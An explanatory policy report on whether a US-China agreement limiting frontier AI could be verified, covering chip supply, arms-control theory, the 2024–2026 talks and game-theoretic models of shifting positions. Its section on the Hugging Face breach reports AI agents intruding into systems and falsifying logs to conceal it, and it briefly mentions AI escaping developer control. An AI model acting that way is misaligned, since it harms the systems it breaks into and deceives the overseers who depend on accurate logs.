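# Verifying a US-China agreement on frontier AI, and how quickly negotiating positions could change

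## Frontier AI, compute and the basic ideas of arms control

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence systems at a given date, and the work of building stronger ones. The United States and China lead that work by a wide margin. Their governments have begun to talk about the risks, but they have not agreed on any limits, and neither could yet check with much confidence whether the other was keeping to one. An agreement on limits would be a form of arms control, a practice that developed around nuclear weapons. It would have to be based on something inspectors can find and count, which for AI mostly means chips.

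### Training, inference and compute

A frontier model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, together with the program that uses them. Training sets the weights by having the model predict how a stretch of text continues, measuring the error, adjusting the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeating this across trillions of words. In later rounds the model attempts tasks such as writing software, and training adjusts the weights to favour whatever worked. Running a finished model is called inference. The model takes in a question and produces the answer piece by piece. The weights fit in a file, and anyone who has the file can copy it.

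Training and inference both use compute, the computing power that specialised chips supply. Training runs are usually measured by the total number of arithmetic operations they perform, counted in FLOP. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on the industry, estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. It estimates 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, but marks that figure as speculative. The H100, an AI chip that the American company Nvidia began shipping in 2022, performs at best about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that speed, one H100 would need almost 8,000 years to complete the Grok 4 run, and 50,000 of them would need about two months. Real runs take longer because chips that work together sit idle while data travel between them. Epoch AI (2026) puts the number of chips in a frontier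 training run in the tens of thousands.

FLOP totals are a rough guide to what a model can do. Epoch AI estimated that Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in November 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a hundredth of its figure for Grok 4. Yet Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145 on Epoch's index of capability, against 147 for Grok 4. Better methods explain some of this, and so does distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Later developers can usually match an earlier model with less compute, which is a problem for any limit set at a fixed number of FLOP.

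Chips in such numbers need a great deal of electricity for computing and cooling. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia with the capacity of about 81,000 H100s, 170 megawatts of power for its computers and a capital cost of $6.4 billion. The site is mid-sized by current standards, with about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the world's AI chips together needed over 10 gigawatts at the start of 2026, roughly twice what New York City uses.

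Compute interests arms controllers because it is bulky. A developer also needs data and algorithms, but those are information, which travels easily and leaves nothing physical to count. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, bases most of its proposals on chips because a physical asset is easier to place under controls that another state can check.

### Who designs and makes the chips

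An AI chip is several pieces of silicon in one package. A logic die does the arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside it hold data and feed them to the die at high speed. Both sit on an interposer, a base layer of dense copper wiring that connects them. Nvidia's designs account for over 60 per cent of the world's AI compute, with Google and Amazon providing much of the remainder, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of the chips in AI data centres, and the memory comes largely from Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea.

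China is building its own supply chain, with Huawei as the leading designer, SMIC as the manufacturer of logic dies and CXMT as the largest maker of memory. American export controls keep out the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and Epoch AI expects SMIC to fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC until at least 2030. Memory is the tighter constraint for now. A teardown of Huawei's best chip of 2025 found logic dies from TSMC and memory from the two Korean firms, which Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled, and Epoch expects those stocks to run out in 2026. Its median estimate is that Huawei would make 1.5 million AI chips that year and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. Measured in H100-equivalents, which count each chip by its performance relative to an H100, Huawei's output would be 880,000 against Nvidia's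 23 million, or less than 4 per cent.

Because so few companies make AI chips, new ones should be fairly easy to count at the factory. Keeping the count current would be harder, because the stock is growing so quickly. Stanford HAI put the world's stock at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to add more than that in 2026. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. An inventory that was accurate in January would miss more than half of the world's AI compute by December.

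### Where the United States and China stand

Most broad tests put American models somewhat more than half a year ahead. An American model has led Epoch AI's capability index since 2023, with the best Chinese model seven months behind on average and never less than four. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. On 27 November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the lag at up to nine months. In other accounts, the gap has nearly closed. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026) quoted Stanford's finding that the leading American model was only 2.7 per cent ahead in March, and on 9 October *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put the lead at around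 3 per cent. The US lead in chips is undisputed. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated on 27 October that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China.

Much of the disagreement about the American lead in AI models comes from how it is measured. The same two models can be 3 per cent apart on a test and eight months apart in time, if the last few points take eight months to gain. The choice of test also matters. In July 2026, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that Moonshot's newest model had "all but erased" the American lead, citing a ranking for front-end coding, the part of software that users see. But UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), based on testing by the British and American governments, found the same model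 significantly below the latest frontier models at cyberattack tasks. The cyber result surely matters more for an agreement about dangerous capabilities.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to the estimated American lead because OpenAI and Anthropic often hold back their strongest models for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs at once. The same article cites an estimate by IFP, an American think tank, that the top US laboratories have about 16 times the compute of the Chinese ones. On past trends, that difference alone should produce a lead of about 13 months, though IFP thinks distillation lets Chinese laboratories recover about half of it. Such estimates are uncertain, and they may not be what influences governments most. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Washington's idea of a sufficient lead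 depends more on how threatening China seems than on any benchmark.

### Arms control between potential enemies

The standard account of arms control dates from 1961, when Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin published *Strategy and Arms Control*. Michael Krepon compares their definition with its early rivals in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009) and calls it the most widely used. Schelling and Halperin started from the premise that a state's military relation with a potential enemy is "not one of pure conflict and opposition". Both sides want to avoid a war that neither intends, limit the costs and risks of the arms competition, and reduce the violence if war comes anyway. Arms control is cooperation between them on military matters to serve these shared interests. The two sides don't have to be friends. Arms control also differs from disarmament, and an early article, *The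 Future of Arms Control*, observed that it need not reduce the level of armament at all.

Robert Bowie defined arms control as any agreement among several powers to regulate some aspect of their "military capability or potential". The word "potential" extends the definition to a technology like AI, even though most of its uses are civilian. Beijing would probably see it the same way. McGuire, who ran US-China AI policy at the National Security Council under President Biden, writes in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that he expects the Chinese government to treat any limit on its AI capabilities as arms control, which it regards with deep suspicion. Donald Brennan's rival definition requires that the measures reduce existing hazards by more than the risk they introduce. In the case of AI, one such risk is that an inspector could learn a data centre's secrets.

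### Monitoring, verification and the two questions about a declaration

Arms control agreements commonly start with a declaration, in which each side reports what it has. Chips, sites and research left out of the declaration are called undeclared. Monitoring means collecting information by satellite, sensor or visit, and verification means using that information to judge whether a party is complying. Verification has to establish both that the declaration is correct, meaning that the items it lists are as described, and that it is complete, meaning that nothing is missing.

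The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) describes an example of both in North Korea. On 4 May 1992 North Korea gave the IAEA, which inspects nuclear sites under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, an initial report on its nuclear material. The material included some plutonium, which the government said it had extracted from spent reactor fuel in a single campaign in 1990. Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and of the liquid waste from the extraction. The composition of plutonium depends on how long its fuel spent in the reactor, so product and waste from one campaign should match. By July it was clear that the samples matched neither each other nor the history North Korea had given for the fuel.

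So the declaration was not correct, and the error suggested that it was not complete either. If there had been a second campaign, there was probably more plutonium, and the agency told the North Koreans that it could not exclude an additional quantity of "grams or kilograms". It asked for access to two sites that it believed held nuclear waste. Officials had briefly seen one of them in September, a building under military control that appeared to have one storey, and learned afterwards that it also had a level below ground. North Korea refused access, objecting that the sites were military and that the agency was relying on information from a third party. In March 1993 it announced that it would leave the treaty.

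The sampling and site visits were monitoring. Verification came on 1 April 1993, almost eleven months after the declaration, when the agency's Board of Governors found North Korea in non-compliance. The Board found that the agency was "not able to verify" that no material had gone into a bomb, but it did not find that North Korea had built one. Evidence about whether a declaration is complete often can't support a stronger conclusion.

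With AI, checking correctness would mean confirming that the declared data centres hold the declared chips and do the declared work. To check completeness, inspectors would have to establish whether there are other chips or research teams elsewhere, which counting at declared sites cannot settle directly. They would also lack the physical evidence of past activity that inspectors in North Korea could get from plutonium, because a chip that trained a forbidden model last year looks much like one that did not.

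### The problem

Harack and colleagues compare states that cannot check on each other to the players in a prisoner's dilemma. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each government gives 4 points to racing ahead while the other side holds back, 3 to both holding back, 2 to both racing, and 1 to holding back alone. Racing then scores one point more than holding back, whatever the other side does. So both race and get 2 points each, although each would get 3 if both held back.

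Suppose each side now has some chance, *p*, of catching a cheat early enough to resume the race on level terms. A cheat then gets 2 when caught and 4 when not, an average of 4 − 2*p*. Honest restraint gets 3, so cheating is the worse choice once *p* is more than one half. Different scores would give a different threshold, but verification can still be useful without being perfect, provided that it makes cheating worse on average than restraint and detects it early enough for the other side to respond effectively.

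Experts disagree about whether anyone can build checks that good for AI. McGuire says any agreement with China would be impossible to verify. Harack and colleagues agree that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today, but think they could with up to five years of serious effort. The danger that might make the two governments want such rules could arrive much sooner. In April 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI capable of crippling governments and businesses was close. According to Axios, the alliance put the timeline at months, not years.

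## What Washington and Beijing have agreed and refused, 2024 to 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on the dangers of AI in Geneva in May 2024. Since then the two governments have agreed to hold a regular dialogue, to keep humans in charge of some military decisions, and to set up an incident channel, a direct line for warning each other of serious AI incidents. Neither has accepted inspections, a slowdown or a cap on AI development.

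Most of the diplomatic movement came in 2026, after two alarming events. On 7 April the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding weaknesses in software that the company would not release it to the public. In July, AI agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. The table shows how long each diplomatic step took.

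| Step | What the two sides agreed | Cap, inspection or slowdown | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Nothing of substance | None | 6 months after Biden and Xi authorised the talks |
| Peru, November 2024 | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | None | 6 months after Geneva |
| Beijing, 14–19 May 2026 | To hold a dialogue on AI | None | 5 to 6 weeks after the Mythos announcement |
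| Washington, 23–25 September 2026 | A regular dialogue, and an incident channel still to be built | None | 24 weeks after Mythos, 10 weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the attack |
| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | Human involvement in major military actions, by the American account | None | 8 weeks after the Washington summit |

### Geneva, Peru and the lost year

President Biden and Xi Jinping authorised the first talks on AI when they met in Woodside, California, in November 2023. According to the Los Angeles Times, Xi seemed serious about wanting an emergency line for AI between the two capitals. The delegations met in Geneva six months later. The United States sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials, according to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI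 risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026). People who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side dismissed the danger of runaway AI as almost theoretical and quickly turned to US export controls on chips. Washington refused to ease the controls in return for promises about safety, a trade that Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, calls "chips for safety".

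The Americans who have described the Geneva talks disagree about what the Chinese position meant. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, thinks Chinese officials were less convinced than Americans that AI would soon match people at every intellectual task, so talk of losing control of it struck them as abstract. Daniel Remler, who took part for the State Department, doubts that China was ever as uninterested in such AI as it claimed. McGuire believes Beijing treats safety talks as a way to get the technology it needs to catch up. Evidence such as Mythos might win Beijing over if it didn't believe in the danger, but Beijing would still want chips if that was why it came to the talks.

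In November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Peru and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Sullivan saw this as proof that the two countries could act together on AI, though neither had to give up much. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither side made its restraint depend on the other's. Each thought the policy wise for its own reasons, and they negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. Verification therefore never came up. McGuire calls the statement sensible but thinks nuclear weapons are probably the only military area where the two would give up the advantages of AI.

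Sullivan urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the dialogue. He told the Los Angeles Times that the administration's approach was "far more laissez-faire" and that it did not seem particularly interested. The two governments reached no further understanding on AI for 18 months.

### Mythos and the Beijing summit

On 10 May 2026, almost five weeks after Anthropic's announcement, a senior American official told reporters that the White House wanted to use the coming summit in Beijing to begin discussing a communication channel for AI. Other officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm over Mythos in both capitals had prompted the change. Anthropic was meanwhile sharing the model with organisations that wanted to fix weaknesses in their software before attackers found them. None was Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request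 for access.

Trump and Xi met on 14 May. The White House's list of results, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers aircraft, beef and rare earths but not AI. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said afterwards that the two countries would "set up a protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. On 19 May, six weeks after the Mythos announcement, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson confirmed that the leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue.

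Six weeks is fast for diplomacy, but the two sides had only agreed to talk, and the summit gave them a date to work towards. The later steps have also come at or around meetings of the two presidents, which were largely about trade, so the timing of those meetings explains some of the apparent speed. China had other reasons to be agreeable. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* concluded that Beijing was trying to forestall new American tariffs and export controls.

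Bessent did not present the talks as a negotiation between equals. In The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, he said he did not think they would be happening if China were ahead. He expected the United States to set rules based on "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" and then take them to the rest of the world.

The only firm restriction that followed came from the US alone. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. Three days later the US government ordered the company to restrict foreign access to both models, and Anthropic withdrew Fable from the public altogether. Washington later lifted the order for Fable but limited the stronger Mythos 5 to approved American users, as MacCarthy and Schonander recount. The order restricted access to finished models but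 did not stop Anthropic from training stronger ones.

### Hugging Face and the September agreement

According to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, nearly 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. It happened during a safety exercise, and the agents falsified logs to try to conceal it. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, in The Straits Times, cites a problem that the researcher Christopher LaRoche raised in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. If agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure in the same way, it is unclear how one government would convince the other that it had not ordered an attack.

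The idea of an incident channel predates the breach, though the breach was a good argument for one. Biden and Xi had shown interest in an emergency line in 2023, and the White House had revived the idea two months before the breach. According to Asia Times, Reuters first reported the planned dialogue on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face made the attack public and two months after the leaders had agreed to talk. The breach probably added urgency to an existing plan, but there is no public sign that it changed what either government would accept.

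The first round took place in September. China's Commerce Ministry described it as part of the eighth round of economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng chaired it, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese United Daily News group's 聯合新聞網. With two senior economic officials in charge, the delegations were better matched than at Geneva, but the arrangement also put AI safety inside a trade negotiation, where export controls are one of China's main grievances.

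Each government published a list of results at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) is the Chinese list. It includes a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", a further exchange in November and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House's list, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), matches it closely. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the relevant lines, in which the governments promise only to "exchange views" and set up the channel.

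The American and Chinese accounts differ in small but revealing ways. The White House reported that the leaders had agreed to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name, while the Chinese list kept the old term. The American text, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), also included Trump's call for arms control negotiations between the United States, Russia and China, which the Chinese list omits. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails for AI because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

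The incident channel existed only in principle. As late as 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. They had not publicly defined an incident either. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would trigger an alert under Triolo's description but might not under Chan's. Both governments would also need to require their own AI companies to report incidents,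 or they would have little to pass on.

Even a well-run channel would add little to verification, because the government sending a warning chooses what to include and the recipient gains no right to check the contents.

### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

Bessent described the American aims most fully on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. He expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also warned against overestimating how far the two countries' interests coincided. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) noted that the plan included no commitment to slow AI development. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*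 (2026) reported that the two countries were still establishing the direct channel, almost seven weeks after agreeing to it.

Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination on AI risks and always keep AI under human control, according to a Xinhua account in Global Times (2026). Financial Express' *US-China talks* reported that he had said much the same about human control at the White House in September.

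Bessent reported the only new understanding the next day, telling the television network CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. Its scope is also unclear. "Any military decisions" would cover everything from choosing targets to routing supplies. But AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in the same interview Bessent also gave a narrower version, that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. "Involved" could also be read generously to include someone who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds.

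*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted on 28 November that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. The understanding did not obviously change any military plan. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026) reports that seven weeks before Shenzhen, the US secretary of war had announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI so that it can decide and act faster than its enemies. He thinks that without clear rules about which decisions people must make, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

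The next round of the dialogue was due in the same month. On 8 October, a reporter asked a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson when the new mechanism would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokesperson referred the reporter to "the competent department", according to *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. By 21 November, 聯合新聞網 was reporting that the date was confirmed as 27 November. At the end of the month, neither government had publicly confirmed that the round had taken place.

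### Movement on talking and movement on limits

Both governments have become more willing to talk. Washington's position changed more, since it had lost interest in 2025 and by September 2026 was setting up a regular dialogue. The change in China's position is harder to measure, because China was already willing to meet in 2024 and objected mainly to the agenda, but Singer sees a real change. Chinese institutions have begun to invest more in AI safety, and the Shanghai AI Lab has run its own tests for extreme risks. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark found the results similar to his company's.

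Neither government has publicly changed its position on limiting AI. So far they have agreed only to steps that don't require giving up any AI capability or that they would probably take anyway, which is why they could agree so quickly without any means of verification. The United States is no worse off than before, for example, if China exchanges testing methods with it but holds back the best ones. But if the United States stopped a training run because China had falsely promised to stop one too, it could lose its lead.

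Trump's remarks leave some room for change. After Shenzhen he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not rules that would destroy trillions of dollars of value, and he later spoke of "joint guardrails", according to Frudd. He also said "whoever wins SI wins". Neither government has published a rule that reflects these remarks. Chan told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

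### Chips, traps and global rules

The dispute over chips has run alongside the talks from the beginning and worsened just before Shenzhen. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its controls to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American AI chips in data centres outside China. Until then, companies that could not legally buy the chips could often rent time on them abroad. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the rule also increased scrutiny of chip exports to several countries, and that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it. The rule came less than a week after Bessent, the Treasury secretary, had described the new dialogue in New York.

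Washington sees the two policies as complementary. Bessent argued that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay ahead, and that keeping humans in charge of military operations had nothing to do with competition. Direct chip sales continue within limits, and the most advanced chip that Chinese companies can buy under licence is Nvidia's H200, which Bessent described as second-tier. He said there had been few orders because China was trying to build its own supply.

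Beijing saw the rule as another attempt to hold China back. The foreign and commerce ministries both opposed it, and the Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if the two sides could not resolve the matter. China has considerable leverage of its own. Its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire in late November, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The broader trade truce runs until 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The presidents should meet again before then, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where tariffs and the truce will leave less time for AI. A new Congress follows in January, and Democrats have signalled that they will press for stricter chip controls.

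Sullivan explains Chinese behaviour by saying that officials in Beijing see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". McGuire traces this attitude to military strategists who describe arms control as a struggle in which great powers protect their advantages, and who think that concessions in nuclear talks helped weaken the Soviet Union. Asia Times reports that many Chinese commentators saw Washington's interest in the AI dialogue as a sign of fear that China was gaining the upper hand, and expected tighter controls to follow. The November rule, two months later, gave them good reason to think they had been right.

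Washington is also suspicious of Beijing. The Los Angeles Times reports that many there now regard China's entry into the World Trade Organization and the Obama-era cyber agreement as deals that disadvantaged American companies, and that they expect Beijing to ask for easier terms on the grounds that it is behind in AI. In an April 2026 memo, the White House accused Chinese actors of copying American models through distillation on an "industrial scale", though it did not accuse the Chinese government of endorsing this.

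The two governments also disagree about who should make the rules. Two days after the September summit results appeared, Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reported the Foreign Ministry's position that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, with US-China dialogue as a useful addition. Trump told the APEC meeting in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not allow it, as Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* and other outlets reported. Washington prefers to work with groups of countries it chooses. In November it signed a pact on AI supply chains with nine countries, and Beijing objected to "closed and exclusive" circles, according to 曾 (2026), in *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*. A bilateral agreement could avoid this dispute because it would need no UN body,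 but Trump's objection to anything that might "control" AI would also apply to a bilateral cap.

### Competing advice

McGuire wants Washington to combine a narrow dialogue on safety with maximum pressure. He argues that China will not accept limits while it thinks it can catch up, so the United States should close the loopholes in its chip controls and extend its lead from eight months to 18 or 24. In his view, a China that far behind would fear American AI enough to value even modest limits on it, and would keep its own promises for fear that superior American models would expose any cheating.

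His plan would work slowly. Even if Chinese progress stopped completely, an eight-month lead would take ten months to grow to 18. If China kept advancing at half the American rate, that would take 20. The pressure may well improve the terms of an agreement in 2028, but it would do little for governments that want one next spring. The plan also relies on the United States accepting limits just when its lead is largest, and Bessent's remarks give little reason to expect that. McGuire himself seems to expect little soon. VOA reported that after the September summit he suggested its results might be close to the most the relationship could bear.

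MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for Brookings, advise the two governments to pursue risk reduction rather than arms control. Specialists would meet regularly to compare ways of testing models and preventing misuse, and each country would act on what it learned without making its actions depend on the other's. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep chip controls, access to American models and China's preference for releasing its models openly off the agenda. The two governments might agree on red lines later, once they had built some trust. The R Street Institute, another think tank, similarly recommends talks without a signed agreement.

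Parallel action by the two countries has a good chance of happening, because much of it is happening already. It suits dangers that a country can reduce on its own, such as a model that helps amateurs make a biological weapon. It would do much less to slow the race itself, because the two countries would still face the same prisoner's dilemma.

Singer, of the Carnegie Endowment, would also begin with methods of testing for extreme risks, and would involve American AI companies in the preparations so that officials don't accidentally give away secrets. He rules out relaxing chip controls in exchange for safety commitments and thinks a grand bargain is neither realistic nor desirable. Liu Chong of CICIR, a state think tank in Beijing, proposes that the two sides agree on common terms for AI risks and on levels of response. That would help with the most obvious gap in the incident channel, since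 an alert is of limited use if the two sides define "serious" differently.

McGuire, Singer and the Brookings proposal would all keep chip controls out of the safety talks, with good reason, because more chips would help China build the systems the talks are about. But Beijing has been asking for chips since Geneva, and none of the three offers it another concession of comparable value. This hardly matters for the dialogue Brookings proposes, which asks China to give nothing up. To get an agreement with real limits, however, Washington would have to find something else that China wants, or wait until both governments are frightened enough to want the limits for their own sake.

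## How a rise in perceived danger changes what governments will accept

The shocks of 2026 got Washington and Beijing talking but did not persuade either to accept limits, though a worse shock might. A shock here means an event that changes, within days or weeks, how dangerous governments think frontier AI is. Each government first decides what the event means, then revises its estimate of how likely the race is to end in catastrophe, and then compares racing with restraint again. If restraint now looks better to both, a bargaining range opens, meaning a set of terms that both prefer to no agreement. The process can break down at any of these steps, and some shocks make racing look more attractive.

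### From an event to a bargaining range

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explains why states that want only to be safe often end up threatening each other. Steps that make one state more secure often make another less secure, and the second state arms in response. Jervis stressed that leaders act on the vulnerability they feel, which may not match the facts. He distinguished between how much a state will give up for extra safety and how likely it thinks the other side is to cooperate. Britain and France differed on both between the world wars, although they faced the same Germany. Two governments could likewise agree on every detail of an AI incident and still draw different conclusions from it.

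*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) uses a simple model to calculate the tipping point between racing and restraint. In the model, two countries compete to be first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can replace human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. Each country chooses whether to proceed cautiously or accelerate. Accelerating improves its chance of being first, but if either country accelerates, both face the expected harm from a catastrophe.

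Suppose, using invented numbers, that coming first is worth 100 and coming second 20, and that a cautious country has a one in four chance of beating an accelerating rival. If both are cautious, each has an even chance and can expect 60. A country that accelerates against a cautious rival can expect 80, minus the expected loss from catastrophe, so accelerating is the better choice only while that loss is below 20. If a catastrophe would mean a loss of 100, the threshold is a 20 per cent probability of catastrophe.

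Below the tipping point, the two governments face an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. Above it, restraint is possible but far from certain. If one country accelerates, the other faces the catastrophe whatever it does, and holding back only makes it more likely to come second. So there are two stable outcomes, one in which both are cautious and one in which both accelerate. Jervis describes this situation with Rousseau's stag hunt. Hunters who trap a stag together all eat well, but each will run after a rabbit if he doubts that the others will stay at their posts. Inspection is most useful here, because each side would cooperate if it could be sure that the other would too.

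According to *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, building nuclear weapons is a prisoner's dilemma, while deciding whether to use them is a stag hunt. Building frontier AI could also be a stag hunt, because a system that escapes its developers' control may do harm before anyone decides to use it as a weapon.

Two governments that both want an agreement still have to agree on its terms. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, divides the problem into two phases, bargaining over terms and then enforcing them. Enforcement is easier when states expect to deal with each other for a long time, because a state that cheats would lose years of cooperation. But the terms will also bind them for years, so each has more reason to hold out for better ones. This problem would be severe for an AI agreement, since a cap could fix the two countries'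 relative positions in the technology for as long as it lasted.

A shock should shorten negotiations by making delay more dangerous, but it does so mainly for the side that is frightened, and the other side can take advantage. Jervis warns that a state which seems to have little choice but to cooperate invites demands for extra benefits. If the danger becomes so great that both sides racing is the worst outcome for each, the stag hunt becomes a game of Chicken, in which each side tries to look reckless enough that the other gives way. Governments therefore have some reason to hide how worried they are, which adds to the doubt about what the Chinese delegation in Geneva believed.

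### An illustration with numbers

Suppose both governments would accept limits once they put the risk of catastrophe at 20 per cent. One initially estimates the risk at 5 per cent and the other at 2 per cent. Then an incident occurs that is six times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not.

Revising a probability means converting it to odds and multiplying those odds by the strength of the evidence. The first government's 5 per cent is odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying by six gives 6 to 19, or 6 chances in 25, which is 24 per cent. The second government's 2 per cent is odds of 1 to 49, which become 6 to 49, or about 11 per cent. The first government is now ready for limits and the second is not, although they saw the same event and reasoned in the same way. To reach 20 per cent, the second would need evidence about 12 times more likely to appear if the danger is real than if it is not.

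| How much likelier the evidence is if the danger is real | First government | Second government | Ready to accept limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new evidence | 5% | 2% | Neither |
| 3.5 times | 16% | 7% | Neither |
| 6 times | 24% | 11% | First only |
| 12.25 times | 39% | 20% | Both |

The table also shows why positions can move abruptly. Suppose two separate events are each 3.5 times as likely if the danger is real than if it is not. Together, they are 12.25 times as likely. After the first, neither government would change its policy, and observers might well conclude that such events make no difference. After the second, both would be ready to change. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* points out that little about the attack on Hugging Face was new and asks why it made such an impression. Perhaps earlier events had already brought many people close to changing their minds. In practice, the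 second event would usually need to be stronger than the first, because another incident of a familiar kind provides less new evidence.

Positions can reverse just as easily, even without proof that the danger was imaginary. The first government's estimate of 24 per cent is barely above its threshold for wanting limits. If a year without another incident is three quarters as likely when the danger is real as when it is not, one such year lowers the estimate to 19 per cent, and the government no longer wants limits.

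Instead of waiting for the second government to see more evidence, the first could offer a concession, such as looser chip controls, that would make the second willing to accept limits once it put the danger at 11 per cent, rather than 20. But if the second government expected such an offer, it would have a reason to claim that it still put the danger at 2 per cent.

### Danger from the technology and danger from the rival

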